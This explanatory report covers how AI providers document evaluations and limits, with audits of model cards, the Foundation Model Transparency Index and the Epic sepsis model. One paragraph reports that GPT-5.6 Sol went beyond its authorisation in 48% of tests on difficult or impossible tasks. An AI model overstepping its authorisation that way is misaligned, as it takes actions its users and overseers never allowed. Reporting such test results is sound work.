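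**96.5% of results lacked at least one basic reproducibility field.** Maximum output length was missing from 95.6% of results and temperature from 93.9%. Both the provider and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, the outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the providers' records included none.

The audit counts a field as missing if it isn't in the project's database, even if the provider printed it on page 90 of a system card. So the figure measures what a reader can find alongside the score. Having to look elsewhere for a setting is still a real problem for a busy developer.

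The coalition has since changed the check. EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight items, including the reasoning budget, the test software and the number of attempts, and each applies only where it is relevant. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that, by November 2026, 78% of 134,652 results were missing at least one applicable item. Because the rules and the set of results both changed, the drop from 96.5% doesn't show that providers have improved.

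**The median benchmark's documentation was 10.7% complete (3 of 28 fields).** This probably understates how well the benchmarks are documented. The website fills in most fields from summaries that a language model writes from each benchmark's paper and web pages. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with such a summary were 93% complete and the others 11%. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks in the audit had a summary, so the median benchmark almost certainly lacked one. The 10.7% therefore mostly reflects how few summaries the project had produced. Some benchmarks without summaries may have excellent papers that the software hadn't yet processed.

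**98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.** This is the most worrying of the three because hardly anyone repeats a test, so errors and odd setups go unnoticed. The concern is not about providers testing their own models, since 92% of results on the current website come from third parties.

In 94 of the 181 cases (52%) where several organisations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. GPT-5's results on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% depending on who reported them. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different models.

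Mix-ups like that are a known weakness of the method. In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the software correctly identified 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks, so some disagreements may be between scores from different tests. The 5% rule also doesn't account for chance. On a test with 30 questions, two extra correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points, which is enough to trigger the flag. The 52% is a rough figure from a small and unusual sample, but a gap of 14 points on a 500-question test is too large to be due to chance.

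### Other formats

Reuel and colleagues compare Evaluation Cards with 15 earlier formats and tools, most of which cover only one part of the problem. BenchmarkCards describe where a benchmark's questions came from, how it is scored and what its limits are, without reference to any model. A provider could link to one instead of explaining a popular test again. Eval Factsheets describe the evaluation procedure, including who or what judged the answers. STREAM is a standard for the evaluations in providers' own reports. It began with tests of chemical and biological risks, where readers must judge whether a safety claim is justified. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate format, easily confused with Evaluation Cards, that aims to make evaluation reports more reproducible and accessible.

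The Fairness Cards proposed by Vladimirova and colleagues add two things that matter to many client developers: the type of prompt, which changed the result in the researchers' stereotype test, and how the tester handled refusals. Suppose a provider sends a model 1,000 requests about each of two groups. The model refuses 50 requests about the first group and 300 about the second, and 5% of its answers about each group contain a stereotype. If the provider leaves out the refusals, the results look equal, even though the model answered 950 requests about the first group and only 700 about the second.

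### Which details does a client developer need?

Developers won't read all of this for every score. A detail is essential to them if, were it different, they might choose another model, change a setting or run their own test. Other details are useful mainly to someone who wants to repeat the provider's test.

| Topic | Essential for a client developer | Mainly for replication |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Version, split, what the tasks involve and which ability they represent | Identifiers of individual tasks |
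| Model | Which product, with which safeguards and effort setting | Hardware |
| Prompts | Type of prompt, and any hints or examples | Full text |
| Sampling | Whether the provider used the product's normal settings | Exact temperature and random seeds |
| Tools and limits | Tools available, and time and token limits | Version and code of the test software |
| Scoring | Attempts, type of grader and how often it errs, treatment of refusals | The grader's full instructions |
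| Trust | Who ran the test, whether the model saw the items in training, uncertainty, signs that it recognised the test | Complete logs |

Which test details a developer needs depends on the product. A developer whose application runs at an unusual temperature needs to know the temperature used in the test, and someone comparing scores from two sources may need the version of the test software. Replication details also help developers who never read them, because an outsider who can rerun a test can expose a wrong score. Providers should publish these details, but in a linked file.

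By this standard, the limit on output length matters more than the temperature, the other setting behind most of the audit's 96.5%. Few clients need the exact temperature, but a limit on output length can make a model fail long tasks it could otherwise finish. The eight items that the website now checks are closer to what clients need, but they don't include whether a model was trained on the test items. Reuel and colleagues plan to add a separate field for that.

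The essential details needn't take up much space. For a coding model, an imaginary provider might write:

"Our model solved 61% of the 400 Python tasks in version 2 of this benchmark (95% interval: 56% to 66%). We ran the test ourselves on the product that clients receive, at medium effort and its normal settings, with no hints and no web access. The model had one attempt and 30 minutes per task. We graded the results with the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer who checked 50 of the grades disagreed with 3. The model refused 2% of tasks, and we counted these as failures. The tasks are newer than our training data. We did not check whether the model recognised the test."

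A developer whose product writes Java or must answer within a minute would know from this that she needs to run her own test before relying on the 61%.

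## How should documentation say where a model stops being reliable?

Developers can infer some limits, such as that a score on Python tasks is a poor guide to performance on Java tasks. Most limits are harder to infer, so the provider has to state them. Providers tend to put them all under one heading, such as "Limitations", which can cover uses they forbid, uses they never tested, conditions in which the model did badly, and risks they suspect but haven't measured. Developers need to know which kind each limit is, because each kind calls for a different response.

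### Four kinds of limit

The imaginary provider of the toxicity classifier might state one limit of each kind:

| Kind of limit | What the provider writes | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden use | "Do not use the scores to ban people from a site." | Obey, ask for permission or choose another product |
| Untested use | "We have not tested the classifier on chat messages." | Test it on chat messages before relying on it |
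| Measured weakness | "It flags 40% of harmless replies that quote abuse." | Decide whether that is acceptable and, if not, handle those replies differently |
| Suspected risk | "It may miss insults that became popular after we trained it." | Look for examples and keep watching after launch |

A developer's own tests don't override a provider's prohibition. If the provider prohibits using a model's scores for automatic bans, the developer can't use them that way even if she finds that 99% of those bans were justified. The provider should give its reason, which may have nothing to do with accuracy. A better model might justify lifting a prohibition based on error rates, but not one based on the law.

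An untested use may be safe. A developer could give up a good tool by reading "not tested" as "doesn't work", or release a bad one by reading it as "no known problems". If a weakness has been measured, she has a figure for it and mainly has to decide what to do about it. A suspected risk is the hardest to plan for, because nobody knows how common the problem is.

Providers often don't make these distinctions clear. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi et al., 2024) quotes the model card for the translation model NLLB-200, which describes it as a research model "not released for production deployment". A developer can't tell from that phrase alone whether the provider forbids commercial use, never tested the model in a real product, or tested it and got poor results.

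### Finding the limits in the test results

A provider can find many limits by breaking down results it already has. The toxicity classifier wrongly flagged 45 of the 900 harmless comments in its test set, or 5%. Suppose 25 of the 900 were replies that quoted abuse to object to it, and the classifier flagged 10 of these (40%). That leaves 35 flagged among the other 875 (4%).

The overall rate of 5% is correct only for sites with the same mix of comments. For any other site, the developer multiplies each type's error rate by its share of her harmless comments and adds the results. On an anti-racism group's forum, where 30% of harmless comments quote abuse, the false positive rate would be 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 4%, or 14.8%. That is about three times the overall rate, and she could not have calculated it from the overall rate alone.

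Some tests omit factors that the provider has good reason to think matter. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. The services often treated simply mentioning a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs used by members of the group and too many replies to abuse. All five also missed too much implicit hate speech, such as a sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a group.

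A provider whose test set contains only open insults can't tell from its own results whether its service misses implicit hate speech. But it can read the audit, and its documentation should then say that similar services miss implicit hate speech and that it hasn't tested its own for this. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers be more open about limits and give better guidance on setting thresholds.

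The provider has never seen the client's data, so it can't measure how much they differ from its test data. But it can describe the test set in terms the client's developer can check, such as language, source, date, length and the share of toxic comments. The developer can then compare that description with 100 of her own comments. If 40 of them are under five words long and the test set had none that short, she has found an untested use that the provider couldn't have listed.

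### Turning a disclaimer into a usable limit

A typical disclaimer might read: "The model may make mistakes or reflect bias. Use it responsibly and test it before deployment." This is true of every classifier, so it can't help a developer choose between two of them or decide what to test. With the same test results, the provider could have written:

"We tested the classifier on 25 harmless replies that quote abuse, taken from English news sites. At a threshold of 0.8, it flagged 10 of them (40%; 95% interval: 23% to 59%), compared with 4% of other harmless comments. We suggest sending replies that quote abuse to a moderator or removing the quoted text before scoring, though we have not tested whether removing it helps."

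The developer now knows which comments to worry about, how bad the problem is, how much evidence there is and what she might do about it. A sample of 25 is small, but even the lower end of the interval is nearly six times the rate for other comments. The last sentence matters too, because an untested precaution may not work.

In practice, documentation seldom goes this far. Gao and colleagues analysed 265 documents that discussed ethical issues in open-source models on GitHub and Hugging Face. Nearly half (48.7%) covered permitted or prohibited uses, for example by warning against generating offensive content or relying on the model for critical tasks. Only 28.3% advised downstream developers on reducing risks, and the researchers judged about a third of that advice concrete enough to act on, so roughly one document in ten contained a usable precaution.

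Documentation most often advised developers to assess the risks of their own application, usually without explaining how. More concrete suggestions included filtering the model's inputs or outputs. Of the documents that discussed risky behaviour, 75.3% only mentioned it briefly, 18.5% gave examples and 6.2% gave measured results. One of the better documents, for a toxic-comment classifier, had a table of the classifier's performance for different ethnic groups, genders and disabilities.

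These figures cover only documents that raised ethical issues, after the researchers had removed near-duplicates, so they don't show how often model cards in general include limits. Most of the models were popular in late 2023, and whether advice is "actionable" is a matter of judgement. The pattern still makes sense, because a provider can forbid a use in one sentence without running a test, while documenting a measured weakness requires labelled data and a willingness to publish a bad result.

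### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital warning system for sepsis shows how much can depend on whether a model's limits are stated. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that gives each patient a regularly updated sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

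Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for how well the score ranks patients with sepsis above the rest (0.5 is no better than chance). In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, where a score of 6 or more triggered an alert:

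| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model had an AUC of 0.63. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, and those are the patients an early warning is supposed to help.

In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. The company said that 6 was a fairly low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and that a higher one would cause fewer false alarms. It would, but it couldn't catch more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. The threshold was also within Epic's recommended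 range of 5 to 8. The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC either, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

The definition of sepsis explains more of the gap. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and set onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria instead and ignored scores from after onset. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Another hospital had counted cases by diagnosis codes and found that the model caught 86% of them at a threshold of 5.

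Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, show how much the timing alone matters. They tested the same model at the same hospital on 77,582 stays and changed only which scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUC | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
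| Scores before any sign that clinicians were treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. The model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so part of what it detected was that doctors already suspected sepsis. All three rows are correct, but only the last one is relevant to a hospital that wants a model to detect sepsis before its staff do.

### What better documentation could have changed

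Epic could have put two sentences next to its AUC: "We set the onset of sepsis at the clinician's first intervention. We have not tested whether the score rises before clinicians suspect sepsis." Hospitals would then have known that the model had not been tested for early warning, their main reason for installing it. Epic said that accuracy figures and training details were available on its customer website, and that administrators could see the full formula. So the company wasn't withholding everything, but hospitals needed to see this limit next to the AUC.

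Epic had developed the model on data from other organisations, so it could not have documented in advance that the model would catch 33% of Michigan's cases. A later study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic could have reported results for such groups and warned hospitals with many very sick patients, but those hospitals would still have had to test the model themselves.

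Publishing a limit doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it, either. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have tested it and been satisfied with its performance.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a different type of model, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage around the time of a suspected infection, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned it locally:

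| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a reliable early score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version outperformed the first at every site, and Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 held up well. But a hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could miss far more cases than expected.

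The last row of the table comes from a limit that Epic did state clearly. The score is unreliable in the first hour unless blood count results are available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without those results. At Michigan, the 60% applies only to the remaining 69.9% of cases, so the model gave a usable warning for about 42% of all sepsis cases. A hospital with a slow laboratory can see from this limit that it has a problem and that it can remedy it by running blood counts sooner.

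Even the second version's results depend on what the tester counts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested that version without local tuning, at the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation. When they judged each hospital stay by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86, with about 6 false alerts for every true one. When they checked throughout each stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, though it also depends on choices such as the eight-hour window. Other researchers got better results with locally tuned versions, so the 0.62 shouldn't be taken as typical.

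### Models that can do almost anything

The sepsis model has one purpose, so its provider can list most of the conditions that matter. People use a general-purpose language model for everything from tax letters to chemistry homework, and no provider can test every use. "Not tested" therefore applies to nearly every product a client might build, so it is useless as a warning.

Providers handle this partly with usage policies, which list what clients may not do. These policies don't indicate how well the model performs the permitted uses, and enforcing them can also create new limits. For example, Google Cloud checks prompts and responses for its Gemini products against a list of safety attributes to filter out content that breaks its rules. A developer who builds a tool for handling abuse reports should check whether such filters block the reports.

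Warnings about particular capabilities are more helpful because many products rely on the same capability. NVIDIA's page for Gemma 4, a model that can read images, explains that the client can choose how many tokens the model uses for each image. Low settings are enough for captions, but small text needs higher ones, so a developer whose app reads receipts knows to try a higher setting first. The page also gives a limit of 60 seconds for video processed at one frame per second, from which she can infer that the model might miss events between frames. The page doesn't give an error rate with either statement, so she still has to find out how many receipts the model misreads.

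Developers can act on some limits straight away without needing a number. For example, Google Cloud explains that the Gemini assistant in its console has no information about the user's own setup, so it can't answer questions like "When was the last time I created a VM?" (virtual machine).

Other warnings contain almost no detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, from 2025, warns that the model may have some of the "general limitations" of foundation models, the large models on which developers build many products. The entry for known limitations in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, only directs readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) likewise directed readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash for the limitations of Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots understand their surroundings.

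Reusing a list of limits is reasonable when two models are closely related, and it avoids separate copies that become inconsistent. But a general model's card is an odd place to look for mistakes a robot might make, such as treating a failed attempt to pick up a cup as successful. Reusing the list also leaves the developer unsure whether the provider checked that the old limits still apply to the new model. The provider could resolve this with one sentence: "We repeated the tests behind these limits on the new model and found no change."

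Many providers also advise clients to run their own evaluation. For a general-purpose model this is good advice, since only the client knows what her product does. It would be better if the provider told her where to look. An imaginary provider might write:

"We tested the model on long documents by asking 500 questions about English contracts of 50 to 100 pages. It answered 96% correctly when the answer was in the first ten pages and 83% when it came later. We did not test scanned pages."

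A client who will summarise leases and one who will check insurance policies can both see from the documentation that they should test questions about later pages and test scanned documents separately. The provider doesn't need to know which task the client has in mind.

### From limits to acceptance tests

An acceptance test is a check that a component must pass before a developer puts it into use, with the pass mark set in advance. Documented limits are a good source of such tests, because they show where failure is most likely. The developer of the comment site could turn the four limits on the toxicity classifier into these checks:

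| Documented limit | Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: banning people by score | Try to make the application ban someone without a moderator's approval | It never does |
| Untested: chat messages | Label a sample of chat messages and measure both kinds of error | The same error rates she accepts for comments |
| Measured: flags 40% of harmless replies that quote abuse | Remove the quoted text, then score 300 harmless replies | At most 21 flagged |
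| Suspected: misses new insults | Ask moderators for 50 recent examples, then review missed abuse every month | None at first; add missed insults to a blocked-word list |

The first check tests her own code, since the classifier has no access to how she uses its scores. The last check has no pass mark because she doesn't know what rate to expect, but it gives her a baseline for later comparisons.

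The pass mark is 21 because she decided she could tolerate a false positive rate of less than 10% on these replies. If the true rate were 10%, the classifier would flag about 30 of the 300 and would have only a 4.6% chance of flagging 21 or fewer. If removing the quoted text brought the rate down to 4%, the same as for other comments, the classifier would pass more than 99% of the time.

To be equally strict with only 100 replies, she could allow at most 4 flags. A classifier with a true rate of 4% would then fail 37% of the time, so she might reject a precaution that works. She should choose the sample size and the pass mark together, before she sees any results.

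In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model before their hospitals considered using it. They calculated the minimum sample they needed, then ran the model on 198,494 encounters over more than five months without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three definitions of sepsis they used. They also checked each week whether performance was drifting.

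A comment site can do the same by having the classifier score every comment for a few weeks without hiding any. The developer should also repeat her acceptance tests whenever the provider changes the model, and on a regular schedule in case the provider changes it without telling her.

A model can be reliable enough in one setting but not in another. When Dutta and colleagues tested how well the score predicted Sepsis-3 within eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital with results like these could use the alerts in the emergency department but not in intensive care. Similarly, the comment site could let the classifier hide ordinary comments and send every reply that quotes abuse to a moderator.

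## How much do providers disclose, and why do they leave things out?

Model documentation ranges from a web page with no model card to a system card of more than 300 pages. Across that range, providers usually report what they tested and what the model scored, but much less often explain why they chose the test or how uncertain the score is.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

The largest count of what model cards contain comes from Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?* Their data are from October 2022, so the results are now history. Of the 74,970 models then on Hugging Face, 32,111 had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so people mostly used models that had some documentation. The researchers used software to detect which sections each card contained:

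| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Anyone who has just trained a model already has the training details, which probably explains the first row. Writing an evaluation section takes extra work, and many of the existing ones gave little detail. By a rough automatic count, 37.8% of the evaluation sections described the test data and 26.9% gave results, which tended to be averages over a whole test set.

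*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 more recent Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5. More than 90% of the 100 cards covered evaluation metrics, but only about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses. The 90% figure does not establish a rise from 15.4%, because the sample was small and may have favoured better-documented models.

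The cards were also hard to compare because they used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information and 52 for evaluation. A developer who searches for "evaluation" could easily miss results under another heading and conclude that the provider had published none.

A smaller study comes closest to counting reasons. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, selected 48 cards of at least 1,000 words from among the most popular models on Hugging Face. They had a language model rearrange each card to fit the template by Mitchell and colleagues, then corrected the results by hand. This revealed which parts of the template the original writers had left blank:

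| Information | Cards that included it (of 48) |
|---|---|
| Performance measures | 41 |
| Test datasets | 37 |
| Reason for choosing the test datasets | 19 |
| Method for estimating uncertainty | 14 |
| Results for combinations of groups | 4 |
| Decision thresholds | 3 |

These cards should be among the fullest on the site, yet fewer than half explained the choice of test data and fewer than a third addressed uncertainty. The last row is less worrying than it looks, because models that generate text or images often have no decision threshold. Toma and colleagues didn't separately count reasons for choosing metrics.

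*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found a similar pattern in ten model cards, five of which earlier studies had praised. All ten discussed the quality of the data, the training or the results, but they contained few descriptions of the factors that make a model more or less accurate.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Hugging Face hosts the work of many hobbyists and students, so its average model card may be a poor guide to what large companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the source of the training data to the protection of whistleblowers. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024.

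The two averages are not directly comparable. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results, gives these companies 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so their inclusion accounts for roughly half of the drop.

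Some companies did become more secretive, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't, even though it was still one of the three highest scorers. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

The indicators on testing are more useful to a client developer than the total:

| What the company published | Companies (of 13) |
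|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Which capabilities it had trained the model for | 7 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the tests | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Tests of whether its safeguards work | 3 |

Nearly every company published capability scores, but hardly any published enough information for an outsider to check them. Wan and colleagues say companies disclose capabilities more than risks because a high score helps sell a model, while a published risk could help someone sue the company.

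Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each earned only one of the four capabilities points, for publishing results. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba earned a second point for listing what they had trained their models to do. They also released the weights, so a client can keep a fixed copy and test it as often as she likes. But neither published risk results at release, and she can't learn from the weights how the company got its own scores.

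No indicator covers why a company chose a metric. The total score also partly reflects how much effort a company put into taking part, since scores rose by almost 10 points on average after companies responded to a first draft.

For six companies that didn't submit reports, the researchers and an AI agent both searched public documents. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and the researchers found information the agent had missed on 8. If experts missed that much after weeks of searching, a client developer with a free afternoon will miss more, so information in an obscure document is not much more useful to her than if the provider had never published it.

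Transparency scores can mislead readers who don't know how they were calculated. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80%, one of their highest scores, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, tied for the lowest. In Mamirov's scheme, 45% of the marks are for safety tests and serious risks such as cyberattacks, and none are for capability tests. In Wan's, about a third are for data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. The two groups may also have examined different models. Developers can't tell from either score whether xAI explained its metrics well.

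### System cards in 2026

The companies in the Index chose their models in May 2025 and have since replaced them. Some newer system cards describe the evaluation setup in more detail. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card for Claude Fable 5 states that its coding scores are averages over five trials at maximum effort and default sampling settings, unless noted otherwise. The card also states that Anthropic took competitors' scores from the competitors' own cards and didn't rerun the tests.

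Fable 5's score on FrontierCode Diamond depends heavily on the effort level, rising from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum effort. An average of five trials is steadier than a single trial, but a client would also need the number of tasks or the spread of the results to judge its precision. The explanation is on page 253.

Providers sometimes misreport the setup at first. Two days after publishing that card, Anthropic corrected the effort level for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, from maximum to high. A client who relied on the first version might have paid more for a worse result.

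Anthropic made a more important correction to its card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It had stated that it used only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles, to train the model, but it had also used the public test set. The scores in the corrected card were unaffected because they came from a separate, semi-private set. The correction gives the kind of information about overlap between training and test data that no company in the Index adequately provided, but only for one benchmark.

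OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra show how a number and its caveat can appear in different places. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it is authorised to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0%. That comparison doesn't include the number of cases. By the rule of three, no failures in 100 cases would still allow a true rate of up to 3%, and no failures in 1,000 would allow up to 0.3%.

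OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more cautious. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had created after training the model, and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A developer who reads only the launch page will see the 0% without this caveat.

### How developers choose what to report

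Providers seldom explain publicly why they left something out, so the best evidence comes from interviews. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had documented generative models on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. Some worked for companies, some for universities and some on their own. Most had adapted existing models, so their answers are only indirect evidence about the largest providers.

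Several model developers had chosen what to measure mainly because it was easy. One said he would pick "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable to document". Another had tested his model for bias with a benchmark that was popular and simple to run. He hadn't reported how often the model made things up, partly because he rarely saw companies use benchmarks for that. If enough developers reason like this, a metric can become standard even though nobody decided that it measures what clients need.

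Others had looked for a suitable test and not found one. The developer of a storytelling model left out the standard benchmarks because skill at answering maths questions has nothing to do with writing stories. This is a good reason, and clients would benefit from reading it in the card. Another developer didn't fully trust leaderboard scores but published them because they gave users a first impression of whether the model was good or bad. That is also defensible if he tells users how little the scores mean.

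Marketing influenced some choices too. One interviewee believed benchmarks for bias and false statements existed, but their start-up, which makes efficient models, had decided to focus on efficiency first. Another asked why anyone would want to share a model's weaknesses. A third complained about competitors who report results on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, using only its loose scoring rule and not its strict one.

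Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every published number is correct. Suppose two models are equally good, and the provider of one compares them on ten independent benchmarks. On each benchmark, its own model has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better by the usual 95% standard. The chance that it does so on at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22%. With 20 benchmarks, the chance is 40%. The provider could then publish only the favorable result, with a correct confidence interval, and readers would have no way of knowing about the others.

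Some interviewees also doubted that anyone would read their documentation. One had documented ethical considerations at length and never received any feedback on the section about bias and limitations. Another found that people who wanted to use his model skipped the documentation and asked him about the model on the chat service Discord. Their doubts are understandable, but a lack of feedback is weak evidence that nobody reads the documentation, because a client who reads about a limit and avoids the problem has little reason to write to the provider.

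The last common reason was that developers saw the work as someone else's job. Those who adapted a model sometimes left bias for the company that had trained it or for its users to deal with. One interviewee assumed other people might already be checking for particular problems. If everyone in the chain thinks this way, the client developer gets a model that nobody has checked.

### What experts forget to mention

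Providers can also leave things out without meaning to hide them. Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019), in *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, asked nine IBM developers to write FactSheets for their own models, using 39 sample questions. The imagined readers were people choosing a model from an online marketplace. Six of the developers later answered a shorter list of ten questions, and a researcher then asked them why they had included what they did.

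In that second session, the researchers found that developers who knew a model well often left out information that a less knowledgeable reader would need. For example, a developer of translation software considered it important to report a BLEU score, which is routinely used in the field to measure how closely a translation matches human ones. A client who has never worked on translation might not know whether 30 is a good score, or that a good translation can score badly because it uses different words.

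Developers also forgot what they had done. In one case, it took several hours over two days to work out how a data scientist had prepared a training dataset, though the original dataset had only 1,000 rows and the data scientist was still available. Most of the developers assumed bias wouldn't be a problem for their model, even when further questions from the researchers showed that it might be. They tended to answer that the question about bias didn't apply.

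They also found it hard to guess what readers would want to know, particularly when a model could have many uses. One remedy is to give the draft to someone who has never seen the model, as in IBM's later method for creating FactSheets. The provider of the toxicity classifier could ask a developer from another team to set a threshold for the gardening forum using only the documentation, and any questions she had to ask would show what was missing.

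A client can't tell from a blank section whether the provider forgot the information, thought it was obvious, never had it or preferred to hide it. In each case, the safest response is to treat the matter as untested and ask the provider.

### Objections to disclosing more

The most common practical objection is the time it takes. One company declined to take part in the 2025 Index because its team was too busy to prepare a report. But writing up what is already known needn't take long. For an experiment on downloads, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 models, averaging about 600 words and 40 minutes each. The employee can hardly have run new tests in that time, so this is an estimate of writing time alone. IBM's developers, however, found even ten questions difficult and time-consuming to answer.

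New tests can cost far more than explaining existing ones, especially if people have to label thousands of examples. Cost is therefore a good reason not to demand a test for every group and every use, but a poor reason for a provider not to explain the tests it has already run. If it can't afford a test, it can say in one sentence that it hasn't run it. It also has to write the explanation only once. If that takes 40 hours and saves each of 500 clients ten minutes, the clients save about 83 hours in total. But the provider does the work, and the clients get most of the benefit.

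Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason to withhold a dataset than an explanation of a metric. One developer whom Tang and colleagues interviewed feared that releasing a dataset would help competitors build the same product, and another's company required a vice-president's approval to publish one. Explaining a metric gives away much less. A competitor who learns that a provider set its classifier's threshold at 0.8 because publishers hate losing harmless comments still doesn't know how to build the classifier. Providers have more reason to withhold private test sets, which are expensive to create and show what the provider is trying to improve.

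IBM scored 95 in the Index and published an estimate of what its model cost to build, about $10 million. Another company declined to take part, saying this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers all do so. These three show that extensive disclosure is possible, but it could still harm a company like OpenAI, whose rivals are competing to build the most capable model and might learn more from its methods.

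Publishing a weakness can also help people exploit it. If the provider of the toxicity classifier announced that a certain misspelling always gets abuse past the filter, abusers would start using it. The provider could instead publish how often the classifier misses misspelled abuse, tell clients to correct the spelling before scoring, and give the examples only to clients who agree to keep them private. Anthropic takes a similar approach in its card for Fable 5.1, which links to a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report.

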